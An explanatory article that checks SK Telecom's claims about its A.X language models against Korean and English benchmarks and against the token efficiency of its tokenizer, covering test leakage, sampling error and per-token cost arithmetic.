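# SK Telecom's benchmark and token efficiency claims for its A.X language models

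## The A.X models and the Korean tests they are judged by

A.X (pronounced "A dot X") is a family of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the South Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom. The company makes three claims about it. SK Telecom's *A.X 4.0* (2025), the description that accompanies the model's download, reports that A.X 4.0 uses about 33% fewer tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes, often words or parts of words) than OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same Korean input. It also reports higher scores than GPT-4o on tests of Korean knowledge and culture. For English, the company claims only that the models are competitive. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) places a later model level with or ahead of leading open models in both Korean and English. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can use fewer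 tokens for Korean text without knowing more about Korea, and it can improve in Korean while getting worse in English.

### The models

SK Telecom released A.X 4.0 on 3 July 2025. The model has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. SK Telecom started from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on a large body of Korean text, a method called continual pre-training. Some of A.X 4.0's ability therefore comes from Alibaba's work, so isolating SK Telecom's contribution requires comparing the model with Qwen2.5-72B rather than GPT-4o.

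A.X 3.1 followed on 24 July 2025, despite its lower number. It is smaller, with 34 billion parameters, and SK Telecom trained it from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens. Financial News' *SKT unveils independently developed 'A.X 3.1'* (2025) reports that on the same day the company named its partners, including the games company Krafton, in a Ministry of Science and ICT project to create an independent Korean foundation model. A model based on Qwen would have been a poor fit for that project.

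That "sovereign AI" project funded A.X K1, which SK Telecom built in about four months and released around the turn of 2026. The company trained this model from scratch too, on roughly 10 trillion tokens. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them, called the active parameters, for each token. Its layers contain 192 alternative sub-networks, or "experts", and the model selects eight of them for each token (one more is always on). The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs.

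SK Telecom released A.X K2 on 29 July 2026. The model has 256 experts and 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, as in A.X K1. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits it with better "token efficiency", meaning higher scores from less training text, about 8.5 trillion tokens. This is separate from the number of tokens a Korean sentence takes up, which is the same for both models because SK Telecom kept the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

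### Five tests of Korean

The Korean scores that matter most here come from five multiple-choice tests. KMMLU is the older and larger of SK Telecom's two headline tests. SK Telecom describes it as a Korean adaptation of MMLU, a widely used English test of knowledge in 57 subjects, which is a little misleading because none of KMMLU's questions are translated. For *KMMLU*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2025) crawled 371,002 questions from Korean licensing exams, the civil-service aptitude test and the university entrance exam. They removed duplicates and garbled items, and kept as the test set 35,030 questions that human candidates had found hardest. The questions cover 45 subjects and have four options each. One is about the main cause of a big gas explosion in the city of Daegu.

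Two of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of 450 KMMLU questions and judged that only about a fifth required knowledge of Korean culture, institutions or law. The rest mostly test engineering, science and trade knowledge in Korean. GPT-4, the best model in the paper, scored 59.95% overall but 51.21% on a hand-picked set of Korea-specific questions. The overall score is now out of date, but it explains why the test caught on. Most of the licensing exams the questions come from have a pass mark of 80%, and no model in the original experiments came close.

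KMMLU also has many faulty questions. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, went through the whole test set and counted 1,284 questions with unclear or ungrammatical wording, 846 with broken mathematical or chemical notation, 512 that lacked something necessary to answer them, such as a table, and 42 that gave the answer away. Together these make up 7.66% of the test. This figure is approximate. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and its instructions counted a spacing mistake as bad grammar and "m2" for "m²" as bad notation, so many of the flagged questions can still be answered. GPT-4o was also not asked whether the official answers were correct, so the figure excludes any questions whose only fault is a wrong answer key.

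Another problem is leakage, where a model's training data includes test questions. Hong and colleagues found a 5.46% overlap between KMMLU's test questions and the training questions that come with it. Son and colleagues offer the latter for training models, so a developer can train on part of the test in good faith. A further 1.88% of the data matched text in the Korean part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages for training language models. Son and colleagues had thought leakage unlikely because the models they tried could not reproduce the questions, but a model may benefit from text it cannot reproduce.

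If a model had memorised every question in that 1.88% and would otherwise have answered 70% of them correctly, its total score would rise by about half a percentage point. That is small, but FineWeb2 is only one collection, and the KMMLU questions came from public websites.

KMMLU-Redux is a corrected version of KMMLU. Hong and colleagues kept only the 100 exams for national technical qualifications that require a degree or long industrial experience. They dropped questions that at least four of seven small language models could answer, then checked the rest by hand for errors, duplicates and leaked text. That left 2,587 questions. One asks when a factory must inspect a sample instead of every item, and the answer is when it wants to estimate the average lifespan of vacuum tubes (the other options are tests that leave the product intact). Models score lower on KMMLU-Redux than on KMMLU but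 rank in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.995. The flaws in KMMLU therefore hardly affect the ranking of models that range from weak to strong, but this correlation doesn't show that KMMLU can reliably rank two models a couple of points apart.

KMMLU-Pro, by the same team, is a new test of 2,822 questions from recent exams for 14 professional licences, including those for lawyers, accountants, patent attorneys and physicians. For most of the licences, the team downloaded the official papers, had GPT-4o turn the pages into text and employed people to correct it. One accountancy question gives five statements about stock splits in an unlisted company and asks which is right under the Commercial Act (the answer is that a split needs a special resolution of the shareholders' meeting). Knowledge of Korean law can decide whether a model passes. Several models scored above 85%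 on the pharmacists' exam but would still have failed it, because they missed the minimum mark in the law paper. The team found no match between KMMLU-Pro and FineWeb2. It also plans to bring in new exams every year, which keeps the questions recent but means that scores from 2025 and 2026 may be based on different questions.

*CLIcK* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of Korean culture and language with 1,995 questions. Nearly two thirds come from six official exams. GPT-4 wrote the rest from a textbook for immigrants to Korea, and four of the researchers, all native speakers, checked them. A question might be a grammar question from the university entrance exam or one about the constitution from the civil-service test. The model receives a background passage if there is one, then the question and four or five lettered options, and must reply with a single letter.

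*KoBALT* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) criticizes CLIcK for using old exam questions, which are widely available online. For KoBALT, seven annotators with training in linguistics wrote 700 new questions, with ten options each, on syntax, meaning, conversation, sounds and word formation. In one question, the model must pick the exchange in which the reply does not settle whether the answer is yes or no. In the correct option, A asks whether B's daughter does well at school, and B replies that the child has her mother's brains, which could mean either, depending on how clever the mother is. In May 2025, fewer than 0.7% of the three-word sequences in KoBALT overlapped with common Korean training collections. The questions have been public since then, so this is weaker evidence that A.X K1 and A.X K2 were not trained on them.

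### Who ran the test, and how

SK Telecom did not write any of these tests. LG AI Research, which develops the competing EXAONE models, led the work on KMMLU-Redux and KMMLU-Pro and, according to Seoul National University's *KoBALT-700*, also sponsored KoBALT. The scores, however, are self-reported, meaning that the model's own developer measured and published them. This includes A.X K2's scores on the Korean tests, since SK Telecom marks the results that come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and none of the Korean results has that mark.

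Self-reported scores can be accurate, but the developer chooses the instructions, settings, rival models and tests, and may not have measured every number in the table. On KoBALT, SK Telecom lists GPT-4o at 44.00 and Qwen2.5-72B at 37.00, alongside unrounded figures such as 41.57 for another model. Seoul National University reports 44% and 37% for the same two models. SK Telecom seems to have copied those two scores and measured the others itself. If so, the row mixes results from two ways of running the test.

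The way a test is run can change a score by more than the gap between two good models. The biggest choice is whether the model answers at once or first writes out its reasoning, which is called "chain of thought". Son and colleagues tried both on a hard subset of KMMLU. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, rose from 17.06% to 27.11% when it wrote out its reasoning, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 30.52% to 25.28%, mostly because it did much worse in the humanities. Newer models are trained specifically to reason and usually gain. Hong and colleagues found that turning on thinking mode raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on KMMLU-Pro from 62.12% to 68.22%.

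SK Telecom labels A.X 4.0's KMMLU result as a chain-of-thought score. GPT-4's older score of 59.95% came from direct answers, so the two are not directly comparable. Users can switch A.X K1 and A.X K2 between thinking and non-thinking modes, so these models' scores are hard to interpret without knowing which mode was used.

Smaller choices, such as the language of the instructions, also affect scores. On KMMLU-Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 58.14% with English instructions and 28.74% with Korean ones on the same questions. The model kept ending its replies with a stock English phrase instead of in the requested format, so much of the drop probably has nothing to do with knowledge. Careful teams also get different results without such a failure. Hong and colleagues report 62.12% for Qwen3-235B without thinking, while SK Telecom lists 64.4% for the same model on the same test. On this evidence,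 a two-point lead means little when the scores come from different laboratories.

### Sampling error

Chance adds its own uncertainty. A test is a sample of the questions somebody could have asked, and another sample of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

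CLIcK has 1,995 questions. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the sum is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, divided by 1,995, which gives about 0.00008. The square root of that is 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, here about 1.8 points either way. The margin changes slowly with the score and quickly with the size of the test:

| Test | Questions | Score from pure guessing | 95% margin at a score of 70% |
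|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 35,030 | 25% | ±0.5 points |
| KMMLU-Pro | 2,822 | 20–25% | ±1.7 points |
| KMMLU-Redux | 2,587 | 25% | ±1.8 points |
| CLIcK | 1,995 | 20–25% | ±2.0 points |
| KoBALT | 700 | 10% | ±3.4 points |

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores are uncertain. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two models near 80% on CLIcK, this is about 1.3 points, so a lead of more than roughly 2.5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

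Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so the comparison is more precise than it would be if their scores were independent. Its precision depends on how often exactly one of the two is right. If that happens on 15% of CLIcK's 1,995 questions, the standard error of a small gap is about √(0.15 / 1,995), or 0.9 points, and a lead of 1.7 points would be enough. But this calculation requires each model's answer to every question. A table of percentages allows only the cruder calculation, which treats the scores as independent.

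## Does A.X need a third fewer tokens than GPT-4o for Korean?

Token counts are easier to check than test scores because a tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, so only the choice of text can change the result. On SK Telecom's own samples, A.X K1 needs 35% fewer tokens than GPT-4o for general Korean, 31% fewer for Korean mathematics and 24% fewer for Korean reasoning. The 2025 claim about A.X 4.0 is harder to judge because SK Telecom worded it in ways that imply different numbers and did not publish the text it measured.

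### How a tokenizer splits Korean

A.X K1 and GPT-4o both use byte-level byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Korean syllable such as 한 takes three. The phrase 한국어 시험 ("Korean-language exam") has five syllables and a space, so it starts out as 16 bytes. To build a vocabulary, a developer runs a simple procedure on a large sample of text:

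1. Start with the 256 possible bytes as the vocabulary.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the sample.
3. Add that pair to the vocabulary as a new piece, and join it wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

In the usual notation, the three bytes of 한 are ED, 95 and 9C. If ED and 95 often occur together, they become one piece, and a later round can add 9C to complete the syllable. Later rounds can join 한 and 국 into 한국 ("Korea"), and then add 어 to make 한국어. The finished tokenizer splits new text by applying the same joins in the order it learned them. The more Korean joins it has, the fewer pieces remain:

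| Longest Korean entries in the vocabulary | How 한국어 시험 splits | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None, only bytes | 16 single bytes | 16 |
| Single syllables | 한, 국, 어, space, 시, 험 | 6 |
| Some common words | 한국, 어, space, 시험 | 4 |
| Longer words, and words with the space before them | 한국어, space + 시험 | 2 |

A sample that is mostly English fills the vocabulary with English words. *Korean Penalty of Large Language Models Derived by the Tokenizer* (Moon and So, 2024) found that four language models, including GPT-4, needed up to three times as many tokens for Korean as for English. GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k, is much better than GPT-4's but still favours English. In *Token Analysis (AI/LLM)*, a comparison of programming keywords, 함수 ("function") takes two tokens and the English word takes one.

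Modern Korean has 11,172 possible syllables, most of them rare, and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counts only 700 Korean characters that have their own entry in o200k, GPT-4o's tokenizer. A tokenizer has to build a missing syllable from smaller pieces. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that this happens more in Korean than in any other major language, even with ordinary syllables such as 피 ("blood"). But these pieces made up only 1.3% to 3.5% of Korean tokens in the three tokenizers it examined, which did not include o200k. A saving of a third therefore probably comes mostly from encoding whole words and word endings in fewer tokens.

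A.X 4.0 has such entries. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean science university, searched the vocabularies of several Korean models for offensive or dubious words while developing their own model, *KORMo* (2025). The words they found in A.X 4.0's vocabulary included 카지노 ("casino"), which has three syllables and nine bytes but takes up a single token.

### Why a bigger vocabulary is not enough

A.X 4.0's vocabulary has 102,400 entries, about half as many as the 200,019 in GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k. It can still need fewer tokens for Korean if enough of its entries are Korean. SK Telecom designed this tokenizer itself instead of keeping the one from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so any reduction in tokens is SK Telecom's own work.

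In a tokenizer vocabulary of fixed size, adding entries for one language leaves less room for others. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) built a tokenizer the same size as o200k that needed fewer tokens for Korean. They then retrained it with more text from the 44 languages where it was still behind. The retrained version overtook o200k in 33 of those languages but lost its lead in eight other languages, including Korean.

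For A.X K1, SK Telecom raised the vocabulary to 163,840 entries. This is about a quarter more than the figure of about 132,500 given by a published formula, which calculates the best vocabulary size from the model's size and computing budget. SK Telecom chose a larger vocabulary because the formula assumes the amount of training text that makes the best use of that budget, while K1 was trained on more, and because experiments with smaller models favoured a larger vocabulary. It also wanted a multiple of 128, which suits the graphics chips, and good coverage of English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

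The 31,340 extra entries add little to a model this large. Each one adds a row of 7,168 numbers to the layer that chooses the next token. Together they add about 225 million parameters, less than 1% of the 33 billion that K1 uses for each token.

Adding entries to a vocabulary also helps less as the vocabulary grows. The KAIST team found that going from about 125,000 to 196,000 entries improved compression by only 2% to 7%. They also trained small models with three pairs of tokenizers, each pair differing only in vocabulary size, and in all three the larger vocabulary gave a lower average score on Korean tests. These models scored close to chance on KMMLU, so this is weak evidence that large vocabularies do harm, but it gives no reason to treat a low token count as a sign of a better model.

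### Two readings of "33%"

On 3 July 2025, SK Telecom described its result in two ways. The SK Telecom page for downloading A.X 4.0 has "approximately 33% fewer tokens than GPT-4o" for the same Korean input. The Korean press release, SK Telecom's *SK텔레콤, 에이닷 엑스 4.0 지식형 모델 오픈소스로 공개* (2025), has about 33% higher token efficiency in the company's own test. If efficiency means the amount of text per token, these are different results:

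| Reading | Tokens for a text that takes GPT-4o 1,000 | Extra text in the same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 33% fewer tokens | 670 | 49% |
| 33% more text per token | 752 | 33% |

The second reading means only about 25% fewer tokens. The difference matters for long documents, because A.X 4.0 can handle up to 131,072 tokens at once. A Korean text of that length would take about 196,000 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer on the first reading and about 174,000 on the second. SK Telecom's project page, *A.X LLM Series*, gives a third description, "~33% improvement over GPT-4o", which fits either reading.

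None of the three identifies the text SK Telecom used. A.X K1's result of 35% fewer tokens for general Korean makes the stronger reading plausible. But K1 has a different tokenizer with 60% more entries, some of which are for other languages.

Both tokenizers are free to download, so anyone could settle the question in an afternoon, but no independent researcher seems to have published a comparison of their token counts on Korean text. Arimbur and colleagues compared their tokenizers with 12 public ones, none of them from SK Telecom. The KAIST team examined A.X 4.0's vocabulary, but the only outside tokenizers in its token-count comparison were OpenAI's and Meta's.

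Other Korean projects show that savings of this general size are possible. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small Korean model whose tokenizer adds about 19,000 Korean entries to o200k. This fairly small addition fit 12.6% more Korean text into each token, which means about 11% fewer tokens. *KorByte-128K*, by dawncr0w, reports 17% fewer tokens than the tokenizer of Kanana-2, a model by the Korean company Kakao, with a vocabulary of the same size. If two tokenizers designed for Korean can differ by that much, a gap of 25% or 33% from a general-purpose one is believable.

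### What SK Telecom measured for A.X K1

For A.X K1, SK Telecom published average token counts for nine kinds of text, alongside o200k and the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3. The percentages here follow from those averages:

| Text | A.X K1 | o200k | Qwen3 | K1 compared with o200k | K1 compared with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, general | 526.72 | 811.71 | 905.82 | 35% fewer | 42% fewer |
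| Korean, reasoning | 5,520.06 | 7,273.03 | 7,890.16 | 24% fewer | 30% fewer |
| Korean, mathematics | 812.99 | 1,173.98 | 1,297.56 | 31% fewer | 37% fewer |
| English, general | 792.28 | 769.31 | 794.79 | 3% more | about equal |
| English, reasoning | 6,052.71 | 5,872.95 | 6,192.77 | 3% more | 2% fewer |
| Chinese | 1,050.24 | 1,069.66 | 914.05 | 2% fewer | 15% more |
| Japanese | 871.30 | 1,040.50 | 935.87 | 16% fewer | 7% fewer |
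| Spanish | 1,059.73 | 937.10 | 1,102.41 | 13% more | 4% fewer |
| Code | 1,693.33 | 1,680.74 | 1,694.26 | 1% more | about equal |

The Korean advantage is large in every row, so "about a third fewer" is a fair summary for K1 on ordinary Korean text. It overstates the saving on the reasoning samples, perhaps because they contain more symbols and English. SK Telecom does not identify the samples or say how many it used, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement exactly.

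SK Telecom also writes that the tokenizer "consistently reduced token counts across languages", with improvements in English and code. Its own numbers don't support this for o200k, which needs fewer tokens than K1 in English, Spanish and code. The statement is nearly right compared with Qwen3, with Chinese the clear exception, but the gains in general English and code are too small to matter. The download page for SK Telecom's later model, *A.X-K2*, describes the same tokenizer as optimized for token efficiency in five languages, including Spanish, even though it needs more tokens than o200k in Spanish.

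The saving on a mixed workload depends on how much of it is Korean. Suppose a company's documents are half general Korean and half general English, measured in GPT-4o tokens. K1 would need 65% as many tokens for the Korean half and 103% as many for the English half, an overall saving of 16%.

The comparison with GPT-4o is still relevant even though the model is old, because OpenAI's current models use the same tokenizer, as Arimbur and colleagues noted in November 2026.

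### Do fewer tokens mean lower costs?

SK Telecom presents the lower token count as a way to save money. This is reasonable because companies that sell access to models usually charge per token. *SNU Thunder-Tok*, a Seoul National University page about another Korean tokenizer, makes the same argument, equating about 10% fewer tokens per word with about 10% lower running costs. But the conclusion follows only if the same text takes fewer tokens, each token costs the same, and the models write answers of the same length.

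SK Telecom's phone call summary service has used A.X 4.0 since May 2025. If such a service summarized 10,000 Korean calls, each with a transcript of 3,000 tokens and a summary of 300 as counted with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the job would take 30 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens. AnotherWrapper's *ChatGPT-4o Latest vs K-EXAONE-236B-A23B* (2026) lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the job would cost $75 + $30 = $105 with GPT-4o. At the same prices, it would cost about $70 with a model that needed 33% fewer tokens and about $79 with one that needed 25% fewer.

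The first condition holds for Korean, judging by the K1 figures, and fails for English.

The second is much less reliable, because prices per token vary far more than token counts do. AnotherWrapper lists K-EXAONE, a Korean model from LG AI Research, at $0.60 for input and $1 for output. Even if K-EXAONE needed as many tokens as GPT-4o, the 10,000 summaries would cost only $21. SK Telecom advertised free access to A.X 4.0 through its own service, where using fewer tokens could not lower the bill.

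A company that runs the model on its own machines pays for computation instead. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders cannot compare the two models' computation per token. Qwen2.5-72B is a fairer comparison because it has the same number of parameters as A.X 4.0 and needs about the same computation per token, so using fewer tokens reduces the total computation. The saving on Korean is probably larger than the one over GPT-4o, since Qwen3's tokenizer needs more Korean tokens than GPT-4o's o200k in all three of SK Telecom's comparisons. How much money this saves depends on how busy the machines are. A.X K2 needs at least 800 gibibytes of graphics memory, by SK Telecom's estimate, and a company that has already bought that hardware saves little by using fewer tokens if the machines would otherwise sit idle.

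The third condition concerns how much the model writes, which the tokenizer does not determine. At equal prices, A.X K1 would lose its advantage over GPT-4o on general Korean if its answers contained 54% more text. Reasoning makes this more likely, since users normally pay for the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. In the phone call example, about 350 tokens of reasoning per call would cancel the $35 saving. If the model reasoned in English, K1's tokenizer would not help with that part.

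Users can turn reasoning off in A.X K1 and A.X K2, which may be sensible for short summaries. With reasoning on, the amount of text A.X K2 produces, as measured in outside tests, could affect a customer's bill more than how its tokenizer splits Korean.

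## What SK Telecom's own score tables show

SK Telecom's figures support its claim that A.X 4.0 beats GPT-4o on tests of Korean knowledge. But A.X 3.1 is behind GPT-4o on all four of the Korean knowledge tests they share, and A.X K1 is clearly ahead only in thinking mode, when its reasoning is turned on.

| Test | GPT-4o | A.X 4.0 | A.X 3.1 | A.X K1, non-thinking | A.X K1, thinking | A.X K2, thinking |
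|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 72.5 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 80.2 | – |
| KMMLU-Redux | 69.1 | 74.2 | 62.7 | 68.3 | 77.9 | – |
| KMMLU-Pro | 67.0 | 72.4 | 54.9 | 60.3 | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| CLIcK | 80.2 | 83.5 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 91.6 |
| KoBALT | 44.0 | 47.3 | – | – | 48.8 | 73.0 |

The scores come from several rounds of testing, so a gap of a point or two between different A.X models means little.

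### A.X 4.0 and the model it was built on

A.X 4.0's lead over GPT-4o on KMMLU, 78.3 to 72.5, is far too large to be due to chance on a test of 35,030 questions. Its lead on CLIcK, 83.5 to 80.2, is probably real too, though its exact score is uncertain because SK Telecom's press release for A.X 3.1 gave it as 85.7. Its 3.3-point lead on KoBALT could be luck, since that test has only 700 questions.

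GPT-4o outscores A.X 4.0 on 7 of the 18 tests SK Telecom lists. It leads on the English knowledge test MMLU (88.7 to 86.6), the programming test HumanEval+ (86.0 to 79.3) and FunctionChatBench, which checks whether a model calls outside software correctly (95.7 to 86.0). It also leads slightly on Ko-MT-Bench (88.4 to 86.7), where models write free answers to Korean questions and another language model grades them. A.X 4.0's advantage in multiple-choice knowledge therefore does not extend to written Korean answers, at least by this measure.

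SK Telecom's own contribution is the difference between A.X 4.0 and its base model, Qwen2.5-72B. There is also a 7-billion-parameter version, A.X 4.0 Light, which can be compared with Qwen2.5-7B in the same way. These are the changes in points:

| Test | A.X 4.0 minus Qwen2.5-72B | A.X 4.0 Light minus Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | +11.9 | +14.6 |
| KMMLU-Pro | +16.2 | +11.4 |
| CLIcK | +10.9 | +7.5 |
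| KoBALT | +10.3 | +8.7 |
| MMLU (English) | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| MT-Bench (English chat) | −10.3 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | −2.4 | −1.2 |

SK Telecom's training took the larger model from 6 points behind GPT-4o on KMMLU to 6 points ahead. Both sizes gained more than ten points on KMMLU without losing English knowledge. Leaked KMMLU questions are unlikely to explain these gains, because the larger model improved even more on KMMLU-Redux (15.4 points) and KMMLU-Pro. But leakage is still possible, because the official exams behind KMMLU-Pro are also public.

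Scores fell on eight of the ten tests in the larger model's table that aren't labelled or described as Korean, mostly by one to three points. They rose on MMLU and on LongBench, a test of long documents, where the gain was 11.1 points. The 10-point fall on MT-Bench looks suspicious because SK Telecom lists Qwen2.5-72B at 93.5, more than five points above GPT-4o, and the smaller A.X model improved on the same test. The 93.5 may come from a different grader or a different way of running the test.

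SK Telecom also compared A.X 4.0 with Alibaba's newer Qwen3-235B, but with that model's reasoning turned off. Turning it off probably didn't change which model scored higher on KMMLU-Pro, because Hong and colleagues measured Qwen3-235B at 68.2% with reasoning on, still about four points below SK Telecom's figure for A.X 4.0.

### A.X 3.1: ahead in Korean, last in English

SK Telecom compared A.X 3.1 with four models of similar size. Its *A.X-3.1*, the description on the model's download page, ranks the model first on KMMLU at 69.73, ahead of Kakao's Kanana-flag at 64.19 and Qwen2.5-32B at 61.93. A.X 3.1 also leads on CLIcK with 77.09, followed by Google's Gemma 3 with 71.03. Its lead over Qwen2.5-32B on KMMLU-Pro is only 2.6 points, close to what chance could produce.

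A.X 3.1 has the lowest MMLU score of the five models, at 75.2, while the others range from 77.1 to 83.4. A model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens with a focus on Korean might be expected to know less in English, but even "competitive" overstates A.X 3.1's result on this test. It does better at following instructions in English, with the highest IFEval score of the five at 87.1, followed by Kanana-flag at 85.6.

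The same page has two values for each headline score. The summary at the top lists 69.2 for KMMLU and 77.4 for CLIcK, while the table lists 69.73 and 77.09. These differences are harmless, but the scores differ more when SK Telecom tests other companies' models twice. Qwen2.5-7B scores 60.56 on CLIcK in the A.X 4.0 tables and 58.30 in the A.X 3.1 tables, which SK Telecom published three weeks later.

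### A.X K1 against DeepSeek and GLM

SK Telecom writes that A.X K1 "matches or exceeds" the best open models in English and Korean. It tested K1 against two large Chinese ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. In thinking mode, K1 has the best score on 7 of 23 tests, ties for first on CLIcK and comes last on nine. These are some of the results, in thinking mode except where marked:

| Test | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
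|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| KMMLU, non-thinking | 73.0 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| KMMLU-Pro | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| KoBALT | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (English knowledge) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (English science) | 74.0 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| AIME25 (mathematics in English) | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| AIME25-ko (the same in Korean) | 86.9 | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |

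K1 leads GLM-4.6 on KMMLU by only 0.3 points, which is small enough to be chance. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 is 3.7 points, but this falls to 1.5 when comparing each model's best score, because DeepSeek-V3.1 does better on this test without thinking. On KoBALT, a linguistics test with newly written questions, K1 trails both rivals by more than ten points. SK Telecom's training data for K1's reasoning included Korean qualification exams, which are also the kind of material KMMLU draws on. Training on these exams is a sensible way to teach a model professional knowledge, but it may help more on KMMLU than on KoBALT.

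The mathematics scores are better evidence of K1's ability in Korean. AIME25 has 30 problems, so K1's 1.4-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 in English equals less than half a problem. When SK Telecom gave the models the same problems in Korean, K1's score fell by 2.9 points and the other two models' scores fell by about ten each. AIME25 is a small test, but K1 also leads by about five points on HRM8K, a larger Korean mathematics test.

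SK Telecom's *SKT 정예팀, A.X K1 기술 보고서 공개* (2026), a January press release, put K1 at 102% of DeepSeek-V3.1's performance in mathematics and 110% in coding. The mathematics figure matches the AIME25 scores, and the coding figure matches the combined scores on the English and Korean versions of LiveCodeBench (148.9 points for K1 and 135.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1). Across all six coding tests in the technical report, K1's total is slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's, 451.7 to 453.9.

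With thinking turned off, K1 scores lower than both rivals on all four Korean knowledge tests SK Telecom reports. It also trails A.X 4.0 by 5.3 points on KMMLU and 12.1 on KMMLU-Pro, although it has seven times as many parameters. A.X 4.0, the older model based on Qwen, looked like the better choice for a customer who wanted quick answers in Korean.

SK Telecom attributes K1's shortfalls mainly to its limited computing budget. That may have contributed, but A.X K2's results suggest it was probably not the main cause. K2 has the same number of active parameters and trained on fewer tokens, so by the usual estimate its training took less computation, yet it scores 22 points higher on KoBALT. Better data and further training after the main run probably mattered more. Some of K2's data came from stronger open models, so it benefited indirectly from other companies' computing. K1's AA-LCR score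 is probably weak because SK Telecom trained the model on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens and then tested it with up to 128,000.

### A.X K2's narrow lead in Korean

K2 has the best scores in its table on KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK, this time against six open-weight models from 2026. SK Telecom ran them all in thinking mode:

| Model | Active parameters | KMMLU-Pro | CLIcK | KoBALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
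| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 80.5 | 91.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 13 billion | 78.8 | 89.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17 billion | 78.4 | 88.4 | 69.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 billion | 76.5 | 88.8 | 72.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32 billion | 73.4 | 80.9 | 66.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 69.2 | 84.1 | 59.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10 billion | 66.6 | 76.1 | 51.4 |

K2 is one of the strongest open models in Korean on these scores, but it is less clear whether it is the strongest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash is within two points of it on KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK and ahead on KoBALT, with fewer than half the active parameters. SK Telecom left KMMLU and KMMLU-Redux out of this table, so K2 has no score on the company's headline test from 2025.

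SK Telecom also wrote its own Korean test, KS-Eval, which has 1,800 questions, and K2 does not lead in every area there either. It beats Qwen3.5 by about one point in common sense and GLM-5.1 by 0.6 in following instructions, but trails GLM-5.1 by 5.6 points in long documents and Qwen3.5 by 7.6 in science and technology. Since SK Telecom published these losses on its own test, it probably did not select its results heavily to favor K2.

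In English, K2 is excellent at mathematics and ordinary elsewhere. It scores 45.8 on Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, where the next best model scores 28.1. On GPQA Diamond it is last of the seven at 85.6, but the leader, Kimi-K2.6, is only 5.5 points ahead, so "competitive" is a fair description.

K2 ranked third of four models on LongBench v2, an English test of long documents. It moved up to second when SK Telecom removed 87 of the 503 questions because they contained Chinese characters. The company reports both rankings.

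### The gain of "32.2 percentage points"

When SK Telecom launched K2, it announced an average improvement of 32.2 percentage points over K1 on 14 tests. The real figure is 18.2. SK Telecom lists scores for both models on exactly 14 tests in its description of K2, and they average 74.8 for K2 and 56.6 for K1:

74.8 − 56.6 = 18.2 points

74.8 / 56.6 = 1.322, or 32.2% higher

So 32.2 is a relative gain in percent, which SK Telecom itself mislabeled as percentage points. Its Korean press release, *SK텔레콤, 독파모 2차 모델 공개… 산업 현장·국민 일상 AI 확산 나선다* (2026), gives "32.2%p", using the usual Korean abbreviation for percentage points, and the English version spells the unit out. News outlets copied the error, including Money Today, which put it in the headline of *SKT unveils second-generation DOKPA model*.

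The press releases also claim a gain of about 83.9 percentage points in long-document and agent tasks. That is impossible if it refers to the two such tests among the 14, because K1 already scored 86.0 on one of them, τ²-Bench, and could gain at most 14 points there. The number matches the average of two relative gains, 153.8% on AA-LCR (from 26.0 to 66.0) and 14.0% on τ²-Bench (from 86.0 to 98.0). The average gain in percentage points is 26.

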